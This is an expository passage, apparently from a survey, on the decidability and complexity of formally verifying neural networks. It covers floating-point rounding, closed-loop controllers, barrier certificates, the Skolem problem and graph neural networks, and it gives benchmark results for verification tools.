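The difficulty comes from outputs that might lie exactly on the boundary of the forbidden region. In practice nobody should trust a network that comes so close to a violation, so a verifier might as well be free to answer either way there. *Iterated Narrow Networks* makes this precise as a *promise problem*, a problem in which an algorithm has to be right only on instances that meet a stated condition. Given a network, a set of allowed inputs, a forbidden region and a fraction δ > 0, the algorithm must answer

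- "reachable" if some allowed input gives an output within distance δ of the forbidden region
- "unreachable" if every allowed input gives an output more than 2δ away from it.

If the closest output is more than δ but at most 2δ away, either answer is acceptable.

In the example at the start of this section, suppose outputs of 0.25 or less are forbidden. The closest output, 0.2689, is about 0.019 away. With δ = 0.005 the algorithm must answer "unreachable", because 0.019 is more than 2δ. With δ = 0.01 it may give either answer. With δ = 0.02 it must answer "reachable", although no input produces a forbidden output.

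The algorithm may answer "unreachable" only if every output is more than δ away from a violation, so verification with a margin is still sound. It is incomplete only for networks that come within 2δ of a violation.

This version of the problem is decidable without any conjecture. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier proof that it is NP-complete for networks with sigmoid and similar neurons. *Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that it remains NP-complete even if no layer has more than six neurons. The theorem holds for every continuous activation function that

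- is not a polynomial
- has a nonzero slope at some point, near which it is continuously differentiable
- can be calculated in polynomial time, along with a limit on its steepness over any bounded interval.

These conditions cover sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and most other functions in common use, including GELU and Swish, which are popular in large language models.

The problem is in NP because an input can serve as a certificate. Small errors are harmless when there is a margin, so an algorithm can round the input and run the network with a limited number of digits. If each of 50 layers magnifies an error at most tenfold, about 50 extra decimal digits are enough. The hardness proof starts from ReLU networks of width four that simulate a computer, and two more neurons per layer are enough to replace ReLU with a smooth function.

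Verification with a margin is in the same complexity class for smooth networks as for ReLU networks. Branch and bound also works for smooth networks, because it splits the input region into smaller pieces, on which straight lines enclose a sigmoid curve more tightly. The bounds eventually become tight enough to decide every question with a margin.

The margin in this definition applies only to the output. Isac and colleagues show how to reduce any quantifier-free linear property to a condition on a single output. For example, for "p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0", additional neurons calculate −max(0, −p) − max(0, −q), which is zero if both conditions hold and negative otherwise. But Isac and colleagues consider it more natural to allow a small error in every neuron, and they leave open how the two definitions are related. Computers make errors throughout the network because they round the result of nearly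 every operation.

### Finite precision

A computer stores each number in a limited number of bits. In a *fixed-point* format, neighboring numbers are always the same distance apart, for example 1/16. A *floating-point* format stores the leading digits and an exponent, so the distance between neighboring numbers grows with their size. Either way, a network has only finitely many possible inputs. Checking them all decides any property of a single pass through the network, whatever its activation functions.

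Checking every possible input is practical for a network with one 32-bit input, which has only about 4.3 billion possible values. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) used exhaustive checks to establish the correct answers for part of a benchmark. Two 32-bit inputs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations.

Wurm treats machine arithmetic as a third source of difficulty, separate from quantifiers and products of unknowns. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer show in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that the effect of this arithmetic depends on how the problem is posed. They compare linear specifications with *bit-vector* specifications, which can refer to individual bits, for example by requiring that two numbers have no 1 in the same position. They also distinguish a network already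 stored in some format from one with exact weights and a separate description of the format in which it will run. The table gives the complexity of reachability for ReLU networks.

| Setting | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Network already stored in a finite format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact network, separate fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
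| Exact network, separate floating-point format with a constant exponent length | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact network, any separate floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

The hardness in the right-hand column comes from an earlier paper by Henzinger and others, *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020). Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer say that result has led to widespread misunderstanding, since rounding alone does not make verification harder. The higher complexity requires both a bit-vector specification and a separately stated number of bits.

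The separate statement matters because a short numeral can specify a very long format. Writing "1,000,000,000" takes ten digits, but an input in a format of that length has a billion bits, which is too long for a short certificate. With linear specifications, a short solution exists whenever any solution does, but a bit-vector specification can force the solution to use all the bits.

Recording a computation in long numbers shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose a computer has 100 memory cells, and 100 numbers of a billion bits each record what every cell contains at each of a billion moments. Halving a number shifts its bits by one position, so if a network outputs each number along with its half, the cells' contents at one moment line up with their contents at the next. A bit-vector specification can then require every step to follow the computer's rules. The question becomes whether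 a computation with little memory but an enormous number of steps reaches a certain state, which is the typical PSPACE problem. Bit-vector conditions without a network are only NP-complete, because they treat each bit position separately.

Conversely, PSPACE is enough for fixed-point formats. An algorithm can guess the input one bit at a time, starting with the least significant, and store only the carries, the state of each ReLU neuron, some information about rounding and its current position. Floating-point addition interferes with this method because the smaller number must first be shifted until the two exponents match. The algorithm would have to store all the bits in between, and with a long exponent there may be exponentially many of them. Nobody knows whether a better method exists.

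Processors use 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits, so a certificate for a real device is short. The first row of the table is therefore the relevant one for a network already running on hardware.

### When a proof over the reals fails on a computer

Most neural network verifiers prove properties of the function over the real numbers, which may differ slightly from the one the computer calculates. Manino and colleagues illustrate this with SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use as a cheaper substitute for the sigmoid. Over the reals, it never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it sometimes does:

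| Input | Calculated output |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286… | 0.93749994… |

The error arises because neighboring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000095 apart just below 16 and twice as far apart just above it. For the second input, the denominator should be 16.00000286…, which is halfway between two representable numbers. The computer rounds it up to 16.00000381…, which makes the quotient slightly too small. A proof that a SoftSign neuron is monotone as a mathematical function therefore does not carry over to the program that computes it.

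The error can be much larger if a network uses numbers of very different sizes. Consider

h = max(0, x + 16,777,216)

y = h − 16,777,216.

Over the reals, y = x for every x between ½ and 1, so the specification "y is at least ½" holds for these inputs. But the next 32-bit floating-point number after 16,777,216 (2²⁴) is 2²⁴ + 2, so the computer rounds the sum back to 2²⁴ and outputs 0 for all these inputs.

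Few trained networks have weights like these, but Manino and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ordinary rounding differences were large enough to invalidate many of the verifiers' proofs. Two correct implementations of the same network may also produce different results if they add numbers in a different order.

Counterexamples found over the reals can also fail in an implementation. Manino and colleagues translated two sets of competition networks into C programs and rechecked 208 properties that other tools had refuted over the reals. For two of these properties, none of the known counterexamples violated the property in the C version.

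In principle, a verifier can account for rounding by using a margin. If it proves that the real-valued output stays more than δ away from the forbidden region, and that rounding never changes the output by more than δ, then the network is also safe when run in floating-point arithmetic. The second proof requires knowing the order of operations and the exact behavior of functions such as exp. In the example with 2²⁴, rounding changes the output by as much as 1, so no useful margin would be large enough.

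### Verifying the program

The alternative is to verify the program that runs the network, using tools for ordinary software that already model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 C programs, 450 known to satisfy their specifications and 462 known to violate them. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11% of the programs and incorrect answers for 3%, and reached no conclusion on the rest.

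| Tool | Correct | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The average tool solved 42% of the programs that contain a single small layer, but fewer than 10% in every category of complete networks. Only CBMC solved any of the 296 problems with networks trained by reinforcement learning, and it solved 80. These networks have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons, which is small by the standards of the neural network competition.

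The benchmark also contains logical formulas rewritten as ReLU networks. ESBMC solved all of the formulas with five variables and four of those with eight, but none of the larger ones. The best neural network verifiers in the 2026 competition handled up to 100 variables. The formulas and encodings differ, but the gap suggests how much harder it is to reason about each rounding step.

These results are for the tools' 2024 versions. The 2025 version of ESBMC gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and no wrong ones. All the researchers are involved in developing ESBMC, though they ran it without changes for this study. An earlier release of the benchmark had exposed a bug that caused many of ESBMC's wrong answers in 2022 and 2023.

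To compute a smooth activation function, a C program calls a library function rather than calculating the true exponential, so Tarski's question no longer matters. The library function's exact results can vary from one system to another, and the verifier needs a description of what it does. Manino and colleagues therefore added the source code of two mathematical libraries to the 180 programs that call such functions. This removed many of the wrong answers from CBMC and Pinaka but hardly changed their number of correct ones. ESBMC reached a conclusion on 66 of these programs without the code, but on only 54 with one library and 35 with the other.

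## Networks that run repeatedly, including controllers

In most of the questions so far, a network runs only once. A recurrent network instead feeds its output back as its next input. A controller also works in a loop. It reads the state of a machine, chooses an action, and reads the new state a fraction of a second later. The controller's specification covers a whole sequence of states, as in "the two aircraft never come too close".

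If a network runs a fixed number of times, a verifier can connect that many copies end to end and treat them as one deep network. Without a limit on the number of runs, no finite network can represent the whole process, and verification becomes undecidable even for ReLU networks with four neurons per layer.

### A computer in four numbers

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite list of rules and a head that moves along an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At each step the machine reads the bit under the head and, depending on that bit and its internal state, writes a new bit, moves one cell left or right and changes its state. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1991 that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine by storing the tape in the digits of a number. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm do this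 with a ReLU network of width four, in a form that also works for verification.

The construction uses base 4 and writes bit 0 as the digit 1 and bit 1 as the digit 3. Numbers that begin with 1 then lie between ¼ and ½, and numbers that begin with 3 lie between ¾ and 1. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it needs the gap between these ranges for its output to change gradually. Binary would leave no gap, because numbers that begin with 0 run right up to ½, where those that begin with 1 start, and a network that reads the first digit would need an output that jumps at ½.

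Suppose the head is on the first of three cells that contain 1, 0, 1. In base 4 this part of the tape becomes 0.313, which is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. (The rest of the tape adds further digits, which don't affect the next step.) Two neurons are enough to read the first digit of such a number x:

d = 1 + 8·max(0, x − ½) − 8·max(0, x − ¾)

For x = 55/64 this gives 1 + 23/8 − 7/8 = 3. The expression 4x − d then removes the digit and leaves 7/16, or 0.13 in base 4.

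A second number, y, stores the cells to the left of the head, nearest first. To add a new digit c at the front of this sequence, the network calculates (y + c)/4. If the machine's rule is "write 0 and move right", the two numbers change as follows.

| | Left of the head, nearest cell first | From the head to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0, 1, stored as 0.13 = 7/16 | 1, 0, 1, stored as 0.313 = 55/64 |
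| After | 0, 0, 1, stored as 0.113 = 23/64 | 0, 1, stored as 0.13 = 7/16 |

A few extra digits in front of the right-hand tape encode the machine's internal state, and a third number serves as scratch space. Each step of a given machine takes a fixed number of passes through the network, however long the tape is. Some Turing machines can run any program written on their tape, so a single fixed network can do the same.

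Verification requires a fourth number. A specification usually covers a whole box of inputs, and almost none of them encode a tape. On the others the simulation is meaningless, and it could end up in the forbidden region by accident. The network can't convert these inputs into valid ones either, because every continuous function from a box to the valid encodings is constant. Instead, it checks the digits before the simulated machine reads them. With z = 4x, it calculates

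e = max(0, 1 − z) + max(0, ½ − |z − 5/2|),

which is zero if the first digit is 1 or 3 and positive otherwise. The fourth number records the largest error so far. The input x = 1/8, for example, is 0.02 in base 4 and begins with an invalid 0. Here z = ½ and e = ½, so the fourth number rises to at least ½ and never falls again. The forbidden region contains only points whose fourth number is zero, so this input can never reach it.

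The simulation depends on exact arithmetic, because removing a digit multiplies any error by four. A 32-bit floating-point number can hold only 12 tape cells. With a fixed number format, the network has finitely many states, so a run without outside input must eventually repeat itself, and a verifier could in principle run it until a state repeats. But four 32-bit numbers have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, so this kind of decidability is of little practical use.

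### How the time limit determines the complexity

The Turing machine construction turns questions about programs into questions about reachability, and the difficulty depends on how many passes the question allows.

| Limit on the number of passes | Reachability for ReLU networks of width four |
|---|---|
| Written in unary | NP-complete |
| Written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable |

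If the limit on passes is written in unary, as a row of tally marks, a limit of a billion takes a billion symbols. The size of the problem then grows with the number of passes, and reachability is no harder than for one deep network. In binary, 30 digits are enough, so a short question can concern a very long run, and the certificate may be very long too. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for this version, whether or not P = NP. Without a limit, reachability includes the halting problem, even if only one starting point is possible.

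Bournez and colleagues show that if the number of passes through a network has no limit, even estimating the lowest output it ever produces to within any fixed error below ¼ is undecidable. Allowing a margin of error therefore does not give the decidability that it gives for a single pass through a smooth network.

A verifier can eventually find a violation in any unsafe system by trying more and more starting points with rational coordinates, for more and more passes. But as with the halting problem, no algorithm can eventually confirm every safe system, because running it alongside this search would decide an undecidable problem.

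The theorem doesn't show that trained controllers behave like computers. The networks in the proof stretch distances fourfold whenever they remove a digit, and Bournez and colleagues expect bounded-time questions to be easier for networks that never increase distances. Networks of width one have a polynomial-time verifier, but the complexity for width two is open.

### Specifications about time

Many requirements for controllers specify when something has to happen. In Bollig's example, whenever a variable reaches a critical threshold, the variable must soon fall back below it. Temporal logics express such requirements with operators like "always", "eventually" and "within three steps". Checking whether the state eventually lies in a given region is a reachability problem, which is undecidable for these networks, so verifying them against a temporal logic with an unlimited "eventually" is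 undecidable too.

Time limits restore decidability. Suppose the threshold is 5, the variable has three steps to fall below it, and the requirement applies at steps 0 to 20. It then means that for every k from 0 to 20, at least one of

xₖ, xₖ₊₁, xₖ₊₂, xₖ₊₃

is below 5. These are 21 conditions on 24 states, and 23 copies of the network calculate all the states from the first one. The result is an ordinary specification for one deep network. If each starting state leads to only one run, the formula needs no quantifier beyond "for every starting state", so verification of ReLU networks stays in coNP.

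A controller's environment may also respond to the same action in different ways. Akintunde, Botoeva, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2020) studied this case for agents controlled by ReLU networks, using the logic CTL, whose formulas can state that something happens on some course of events or on every course of events. Verification is undecidable for full CTL but decidable when the formulas have time limits. The time-limited problem is PSPACE-hard, and their upper bound is coNEXPTIME, the counterpart of NEXPTIME for "no" answers. The complexity is higher partly because formulas can alternate between "some" and "every", and partly because there are so many courses of events, about a million after 20 steps with two possible responses each.

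### The Skolem problem

The networks that simulate Turing machines use ReLU neurons to choose between cases. A linear map has no such choices, yet repeating one can lead to questions that nobody knows how to answer. Consider the map that replaces the pair (a, b) by (b, b − 2a). Starting from (1, 1), the first coordinate takes the values

1, 1, −1, −3, −1, 5, 7, −3, −17, −11, 23, 45, −1, −91, …

The sequence never equals zero, and in this case the proof is simple. If b is odd, then b − 2a is odd too, so every value is odd. Checking the first few terms would not have shown this, because the sequence grows overall but returns to −1 at the thirteenth value.

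The general question, known as the Skolem problem, is whether repeatedly applying a linear map with fractional coefficients ever takes a given point to a given hyperplane through the origin (here, the line a = 0). Bacik, Karimov and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences*, report that its decidability was still open in July 2026, after almost a century. Algorithms exist for maps with up to four coordinates, but none is known for five. They also give a specific sequence, in which each term depends on the previous six, for which they cannot solve the problem. The mathematician Terence Tao called this "faintly outrageous", since it amounts to being unable to decide the halting problem for linear machines.

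As with ReLU networks, a search finds a zero if there is one, but proving that there is none is difficult. Skolem, Mahler and Lech proved that, apart from zeros that recur at regular intervals, such a sequence has only finitely many. But no known proof provides a way to tell when the last one has passed. Parity arguments, and similar arguments about divisibility by other numbers, don't always work either. The Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, … are never zero, because the sum of two positive numbers is positive, but for every whole number m greater than 1, some of them are divisible by m. According to Bacik and colleagues, the Skolem problem is decidable if certain widely used heuristics about the gaps between prime numbers are correct.

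Safety specifications more often concern a half-space, for example "this coordinate is never negative". Checking this is called the positivity problem, and it is at least as hard as checking whether a sequence ever reaches zero. A sequence u of integers avoids zero exactly when u² − 1 is never negative, and u² − 1 follows a linear rule of the same kind, though usually a longer one. The positivity problem is decidable for rules that use up to five previous terms. An algorithm for six would imply substantial new results about how closely fractions can approximate certain numbers. So nobody knows whether safety over an unlimited time is decidable, even for a network without activation functions, whose single-pass verification needs only linear programming.

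### Following a controller step by step

Most closed-loop verifiers set a time limit. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes a typical task by a set of starting states, a goal, a set of unsafe states and a number of steps. Every run must reach the goal at some point and never enter an unsafe state. The next state depends on the current state, the machine's physics, the controller's output and a bounded disturbance.

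A common method is to compute a set that contains every state the system can reach in one step, then use it as the starting set for the next step. The method is sound, but each set also contains states that the system can't reach, and these can lead to even more unreachable states in the next step.

For example, let x be a drone's deviation from its intended height. At each step the controller adds a correction

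u = ½·max(0, −x) − ½·max(0, x),

which equals −½x, so the deviation is halved. Suppose x starts between −1 and 1, and a deviation of 2 or more is unsafe. Interval arithmetic places u between −½ and ½, and then x + u between −1.5 and 1.5. It treats x and u as unrelated, although u always has the opposite sign. After two steps the interval already extends to 2.25, and the verifier raises a false alarm. After ten steps it extends to about 58, while the true deviation is below 0.001.

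Bounds that express u as a linear function of x, like CROWN's, solve this problem, but with several coordinates a verifier can also lose the relations between them. If each step rotates the plane by 45 degrees, an upright square returns to its original position after eight steps. A verifier that encloses the result in an upright square after every step gets a square 16 times as wide as the original.

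To limit this growth, some tools describe each state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval for the error. Others translate the whole run into one mixed-integer linear program, which preserves the relations between steps but doesn't scale to large networks. Akinwande and colleagues also analyze the whole run at once, but use the methods that worked best for single networks. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, encloses the nonlinear physics between linear bounds so that a graphics processor can propagate bounds through the physics and all the copies of the network. If the result is too loose, the algorithm splits either a neuron or the range of a state variable. They report significant improvements over existing tools.

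### The control competition

Developers of closed-loop verifiers compare their tools every year at ARCH-COMP, a competition without a ranking. In 2026 they ran four tools on 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). The controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, which makes them far smaller than the largest networks in the competition for networks that run only once. The table shows how long three of the tools took to complete a proof.

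| Task | Simulated time | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 10 s | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 1 s | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Navigation, robust training | 6 s | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
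| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | no proof | – | no proof |

The quadrotor has 12 state variables and runs for 50 control steps. CROWN-Reach divided the starting region into 1,024 parts to get its proof, and JuliaReach succeeded only for a region a hundredth as wide in each dimension. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but the developers trained the second on sets of states instead of single states. CORA verified the second controller about 180 times as fast as the first.

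In the docking task, a spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches another craft. CORA's simulations look stable, but its enclosure of the reachable states grows out of control, and JuliaReach proved the property only after halving the range of starting velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear specification. The margin is also thin, since the fastest permitted start at the corner of the starting region nearest the other craft is within 2% of the speed limit.

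The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, while the other three model it as acting at fixed intervals. For one pendulum, those three proved that a controller acting 20 times per second meets the specification, but immrax found a run that violates it under continuous control. A closed-loop proof therefore depends on a correct model of the timing and the physics as well as the network.

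Progress has been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks as the 2026 report, and the returning tools solved almost the same tasks in both years. The main change in 2026 was speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Certificates for all time

A barrier certificate can prove safety without a time limit. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

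- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B is also at most 0 at the next state.

The first and third conditions imply that B never becomes positive during a run, and the second then implies that the run never reaches an unsafe state. For the drone, B(x) = |x| − 1 satisfies all three. It is at most 0 for every starting deviation and at least 1 for every unsafe one. If |x| is at most 1, the next deviation is at most ½, so the third condition holds. This argument covers all future steps, while interval arithmetic failed after two.

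If time is continuous, a sufficient replacement for the third condition is that B never increases along a trajectory.

In discrete time, the third condition involves only one pass through the controller. Since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), the certificate in the example is a small ReLU network. If the physics is also piecewise linear, a verifier for single passes can check all three conditions. The question about unlimited time then becomes a coNP problem, but only once someone has found a certificate.

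The obvious candidate for a barrier certificate, the set of starting states, can fail even if the system is safe. Suppose the 45-degree rotation starts in the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and a first coordinate of 2 or more is unsafe. The square doesn't give a certificate, because its corner (1, 1) moves to (0, √2), which is outside the square. A circle works, because the function x² + y² − 2 is at most 0 on the square, positive at every unsafe state, and unchanged by rotation. Researchers also train neural networks to serve as certificates and then verify that they meet the conditions.

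A Lyapunov function is a related certificate that shows a system settles at a target state. It is a continuous function V that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases at every step that starts away from the target. If the controller and the physics are continuous and the system stays within a closed, bounded region, every run then approaches the target. For the drone, V(x) = |x| works because each step halves it. A Lyapunov function can also prove safety. If V is at most c at every starting state and greater than c at every unsafe one, then V − c is a barrier certificate.

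No type of certificate that an algorithm can check covers every safe system. Otherwise, an algorithm could eventually confirm every safe network of width four by trying all possible certificates, which is impossible. The set of all states that a safe system ever reaches has the required properties, but the chosen language may have no formula that describes it or any other suitable set.

### Proving a simpler controller safe first

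Engineers often know which actions are safe even if they can't predict which one a network will choose. Consider a car that is d meters from an obstacle and moving at v meters per second. If it brakes at 5 meters per second squared, it needs v²/10 meters to stop, so it can avoid a collision as long as v² ≤ 10d. Suppose the controller decides once per second whether to brake or to accelerate at 2 meters per second squared. Accelerating for a second moves the car v + 1 meters and raises its speed to v + 2, so it is safe if

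(v + 2)² ≤ 10(d − v − 1).

At 20 meters per second, this requires a distance of at least 69.4 meters. Any controller that starts with enough distance to stop, and accelerates only when this inequality holds, avoids the obstacle forever. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller chooses.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses this idea to prove that neural controllers are safe for unlimited time. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proving properties of programs that interact with physical processes, which it describes with differential equations. One first proves in this logic that a set of permitted actions is safe. A verifier then shows, in a single pass, that the network always outputs one of these actions. Together, the two proofs show that the whole system is safe.

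The condition for the car contains v², and such products are common in specifications derived from physics. Standard verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a method that splits a polynomial specification into linear queries for an existing verifier and uses exact reasoning where the linear approximation is too coarse. The method is sound and complete for networks built from linear pieces. Completeness is possible because real arithmetic with multiplication is decidable.

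Teuber and colleagues tested the approach on networks that tell a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The ARCH-COMP version of this task covers only ten one-second steps, and the tools fix in advance how strongly the pilot responds. The networks are safe for two of the four initial climb rates if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but for only one if the pilot makes the worst choice. Teuber and colleagues proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios, and in unsafe ones they identified all the regions where the networks choose a forbidden action.

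## Graph neural networks

A graph neural network repeats one calculation across the nodes of a graph, such as the atoms of a molecule or the users of a social network, much as a recurrent network repeats one over time. The same trained network accepts graphs of any size, so a specification can cover infinitely many graphs, each with its own possible inputs.

The most common type is the *message-passing network*. Each node starts with a label, which is a list of numbers. In every round, each node adds up its neighbors' labels, and a small feedforward network computes the node's new label from this sum and the old label. All nodes use the same feedforward network.

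Suppose a graph has three nodes, u, v and w, and its only edges connect v to u and to w. Each node's label is a single number, and its new label is max(0, sum of its neighbors' labels − its own label).

| | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| After one round | max(0, 2 − 1) = 1 | max(0, 1 + 0 − 2) = 0 | max(0, 2 − 0) = 2 |
| After two rounds | max(0, 0 − 1) = 0 | max(0, 1 + 2 − 0) = 3 | max(0, 0 − 2) = 0 |

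If w starts at 3 instead of 0, v has the label 2 after one round, and u ends at 1 instead of 0. The change at w affects u, although no edge joins them, because information travels one edge further in each round.

A *node classifier* takes its output from the final label of one chosen node. A *graph classifier* adds up the final labels of all nodes and passes the total through one more feedforward network. For any fixed graph, the rounds together form a single ReLU network whose inputs are the starting labels, so the methods for ordinary networks apply. The new difficulty comes from specifications that do not fix the graph.

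### Graphs of unlimited size

*Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) gives the first general results about such specifications. It proves that reachability for graph classifiers is undecidable if the input specification allows graphs of any size, with enough neighbors per node and sufficiently expressive labels. This holds even for an output specification as simple as "the output is 0". Robustness, defined as one class scoring higher than all others on every permitted graph, is also undecidable.

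The proof encodes Post's correspondence problem. Each tile in this problem has one word on its upper half and another on its lower half. The question is whether one can lay tiles in a row, using each type as often as necessary, so that the upper and lower halves spell the same text. Sälzer and Lange's example has three types:

| Tile | Upper half | Lower half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | aab | aa |
| 2 | b | abb |
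| 3 | ba | bb |

The order 1, 3, 1, 2 is a solution because both halves read aabbaaabb. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a solution exists, since nothing limits how long the shortest solution may be.

A graph can encode a solution as two chains of nodes, one for the upper text and one for the lower, with each node labeled by its letter. Edges between the chains mark where each tile begins. With some auxiliary nodes and labels, each node can check its part of the solution using only its own label and the sum of its neighbors' labels, so one round of message passing is enough.

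Each check produces a number that is zero if the condition holds and positive otherwise. For example, the expression

max(0, −x) + max(0, x − 1) + max(0, ½ − |x − ½|)

is zero only if x is 0 or 1. To require two conditions at once, the network adds their numbers f and g. To require at least one of them, it computes

max(0, g − k·max(0, 1 − f)),

which works if g never exceeds k, and f is always either zero or at least 1. The classifier then adds up the results from all nodes. None of them is negative, so the total is zero only if every node passes every check. The network therefore outputs 0 on some graph exactly when the tiles have a solution.

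As with networks that run repeatedly, a search can find every violation, but no algorithm can confirm the safety of every safe system. For graph neural networks, the search runs an ordinary ReLU verifier on one graph structure after another.

### What one node can see

After k rounds, a node's label depends only on nodes at most k edges away. If the specification also limits every node to at most d neighbors, the number of these nodes is bounded regardless of the graph's size. Sälzer and Lange prove that reachability for node classifiers is then decidable. The input specification may put linear conditions on the labels within a fixed distance of the chosen node, and the output specification may consist of linear inequalities.

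The proof replaces the node's surroundings with a tree. Suppose a network runs for two rounds on a triangle with nodes a, b and c. The result for a is the same as for the middle node of the chain

c – b – a – c – b.

In both graphs, a has the neighbors b and c. The two nodes next to the middle of the chain also have the same neighbors as in the triangle, so they get the right labels in the first round, and a gets the right label in the second. The ends of the chain get wrong labels, but these don't affect a by the second round.

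There are only finitely many tree shapes with depth k and at most d neighbors per node. For each one, the verifier builds the corresponding ReLU network and solves an ordinary reachability problem. This takes a lot of computation. With three rounds and at most ten neighbors per node, the largest tree has 911 nodes, and if each label has 50 numbers, the ReLU network has 45,550 inputs.

Most research on the robustness of graph networks starts from a known graph and allows a limited number of changes to it. Such specifications limit the degree, so verification is decidable for node classifiers. But verification becomes undecidable for node classifiers too if the specification requires some node to have an edge to every other node, because this node can collect the results of all the checks. Sälzer and Lange left open the cases between their two theorems, including node classifiers on graphs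 where nodes can have any number of neighbors but none has to be connected to all the others.

### Translating a network into a formula

*Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (Benedikt, Lu and Tan, 2024), which expands a conference paper written with Motik, and *A Logic for Reasoning About Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks* (Nunn, Sälzer and colleagues, 2024) take a different approach. Each gives a logic that expresses exactly what a class of networks can compute. An algorithm that decides whether a formula of this logic is true of some node in some graph can then also verify the networks. In this setting, a node can have any number of neighbors, but its starting label only records which of finitely many colors it has.

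The logics describe a node by counting its neighbors and comparing the counts with linear inequalities. "At least twice as many green neighbors as red ones" becomes

#green − 2·#red ≥ 0.

A network can compute the same property with truncated ReLU, the function max(0, min(1, z)). If every green node has a 1 in one position of its label and every red node has a 1 in another, the network adds up both positions over the neighbors and applies truncated ReLU to

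#green − 2·#red + 1.

Five green and two red neighbors give z = 2, which the function cuts to 1. Three green and two red neighbors give 0. Because counts are whole numbers, the result is always 1 or 0, and later rounds can treat it as a new color. The network can therefore express nested properties, such as "at least three neighbors that have at least twice as many green neighbors as red ones".

The translation also works in the other direction, from networks to formulas. Suppose a neuron multiplies the number of green neighbors by ⅓ and applies truncated ReLU. The result is always 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, and it is ⅔ exactly when the node has two green neighbors. Benedikt and colleagues prove that a network with truncated ReLU and rational weights produces only finitely many labels over all graphs. They write one formula for each label, and the formulas for the next round count the neighbors with each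 label. With irrational weights there can be infinitely many labels, since √2·s − t takes infinitely many values between 0 and 1 when s and t are whole numbers.

Let N be the formula for a network. The specification "every node that the network accepts has property P" holds if no node in any graph satisfies "N and not P". For networks that only add up neighbors' labels, deciding whether the network accepts any node at all is PSPACE-complete. Nunn and colleagues proved this for integer weights, and Benedikt and colleagues for fractional ones. Hardness already follows from Richard Ladner's 1977 proof of PSPACE-hardness for a standard logic whose formulas nest "every neighbor has the property…" and "some neighbor has the property…".

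### How a graph can multiply

Networks become more expressive if each round can also use the sum of the labels over the whole graph, which is called *global readout*. In a directed graph, expressiveness also depends on whether a node sums labels only along its outgoing edges or along incoming ones as well. The table shows the complexity of deciding whether a network with fractional weights accepts some node of some graph, when nodes can have any number of neighbors.

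| Sums available | Truncated ReLU | Ordinary ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing neighbors | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Neighbors in both directions | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
| Outgoing neighbors and whole graph | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Neighbors in both directions and whole graph | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The results for both directions also hold for undirected graphs. The result in the second row therefore answers much of the question that Sälzer and Lange left open. Verification is undecidable for node classifiers with ordinary ReLU if the number of neighbors is unlimited, even if the classifiers never use global readout. Ordinary ReLU lets a node pass on a count of any size, while truncated ReLU caps it at 1.

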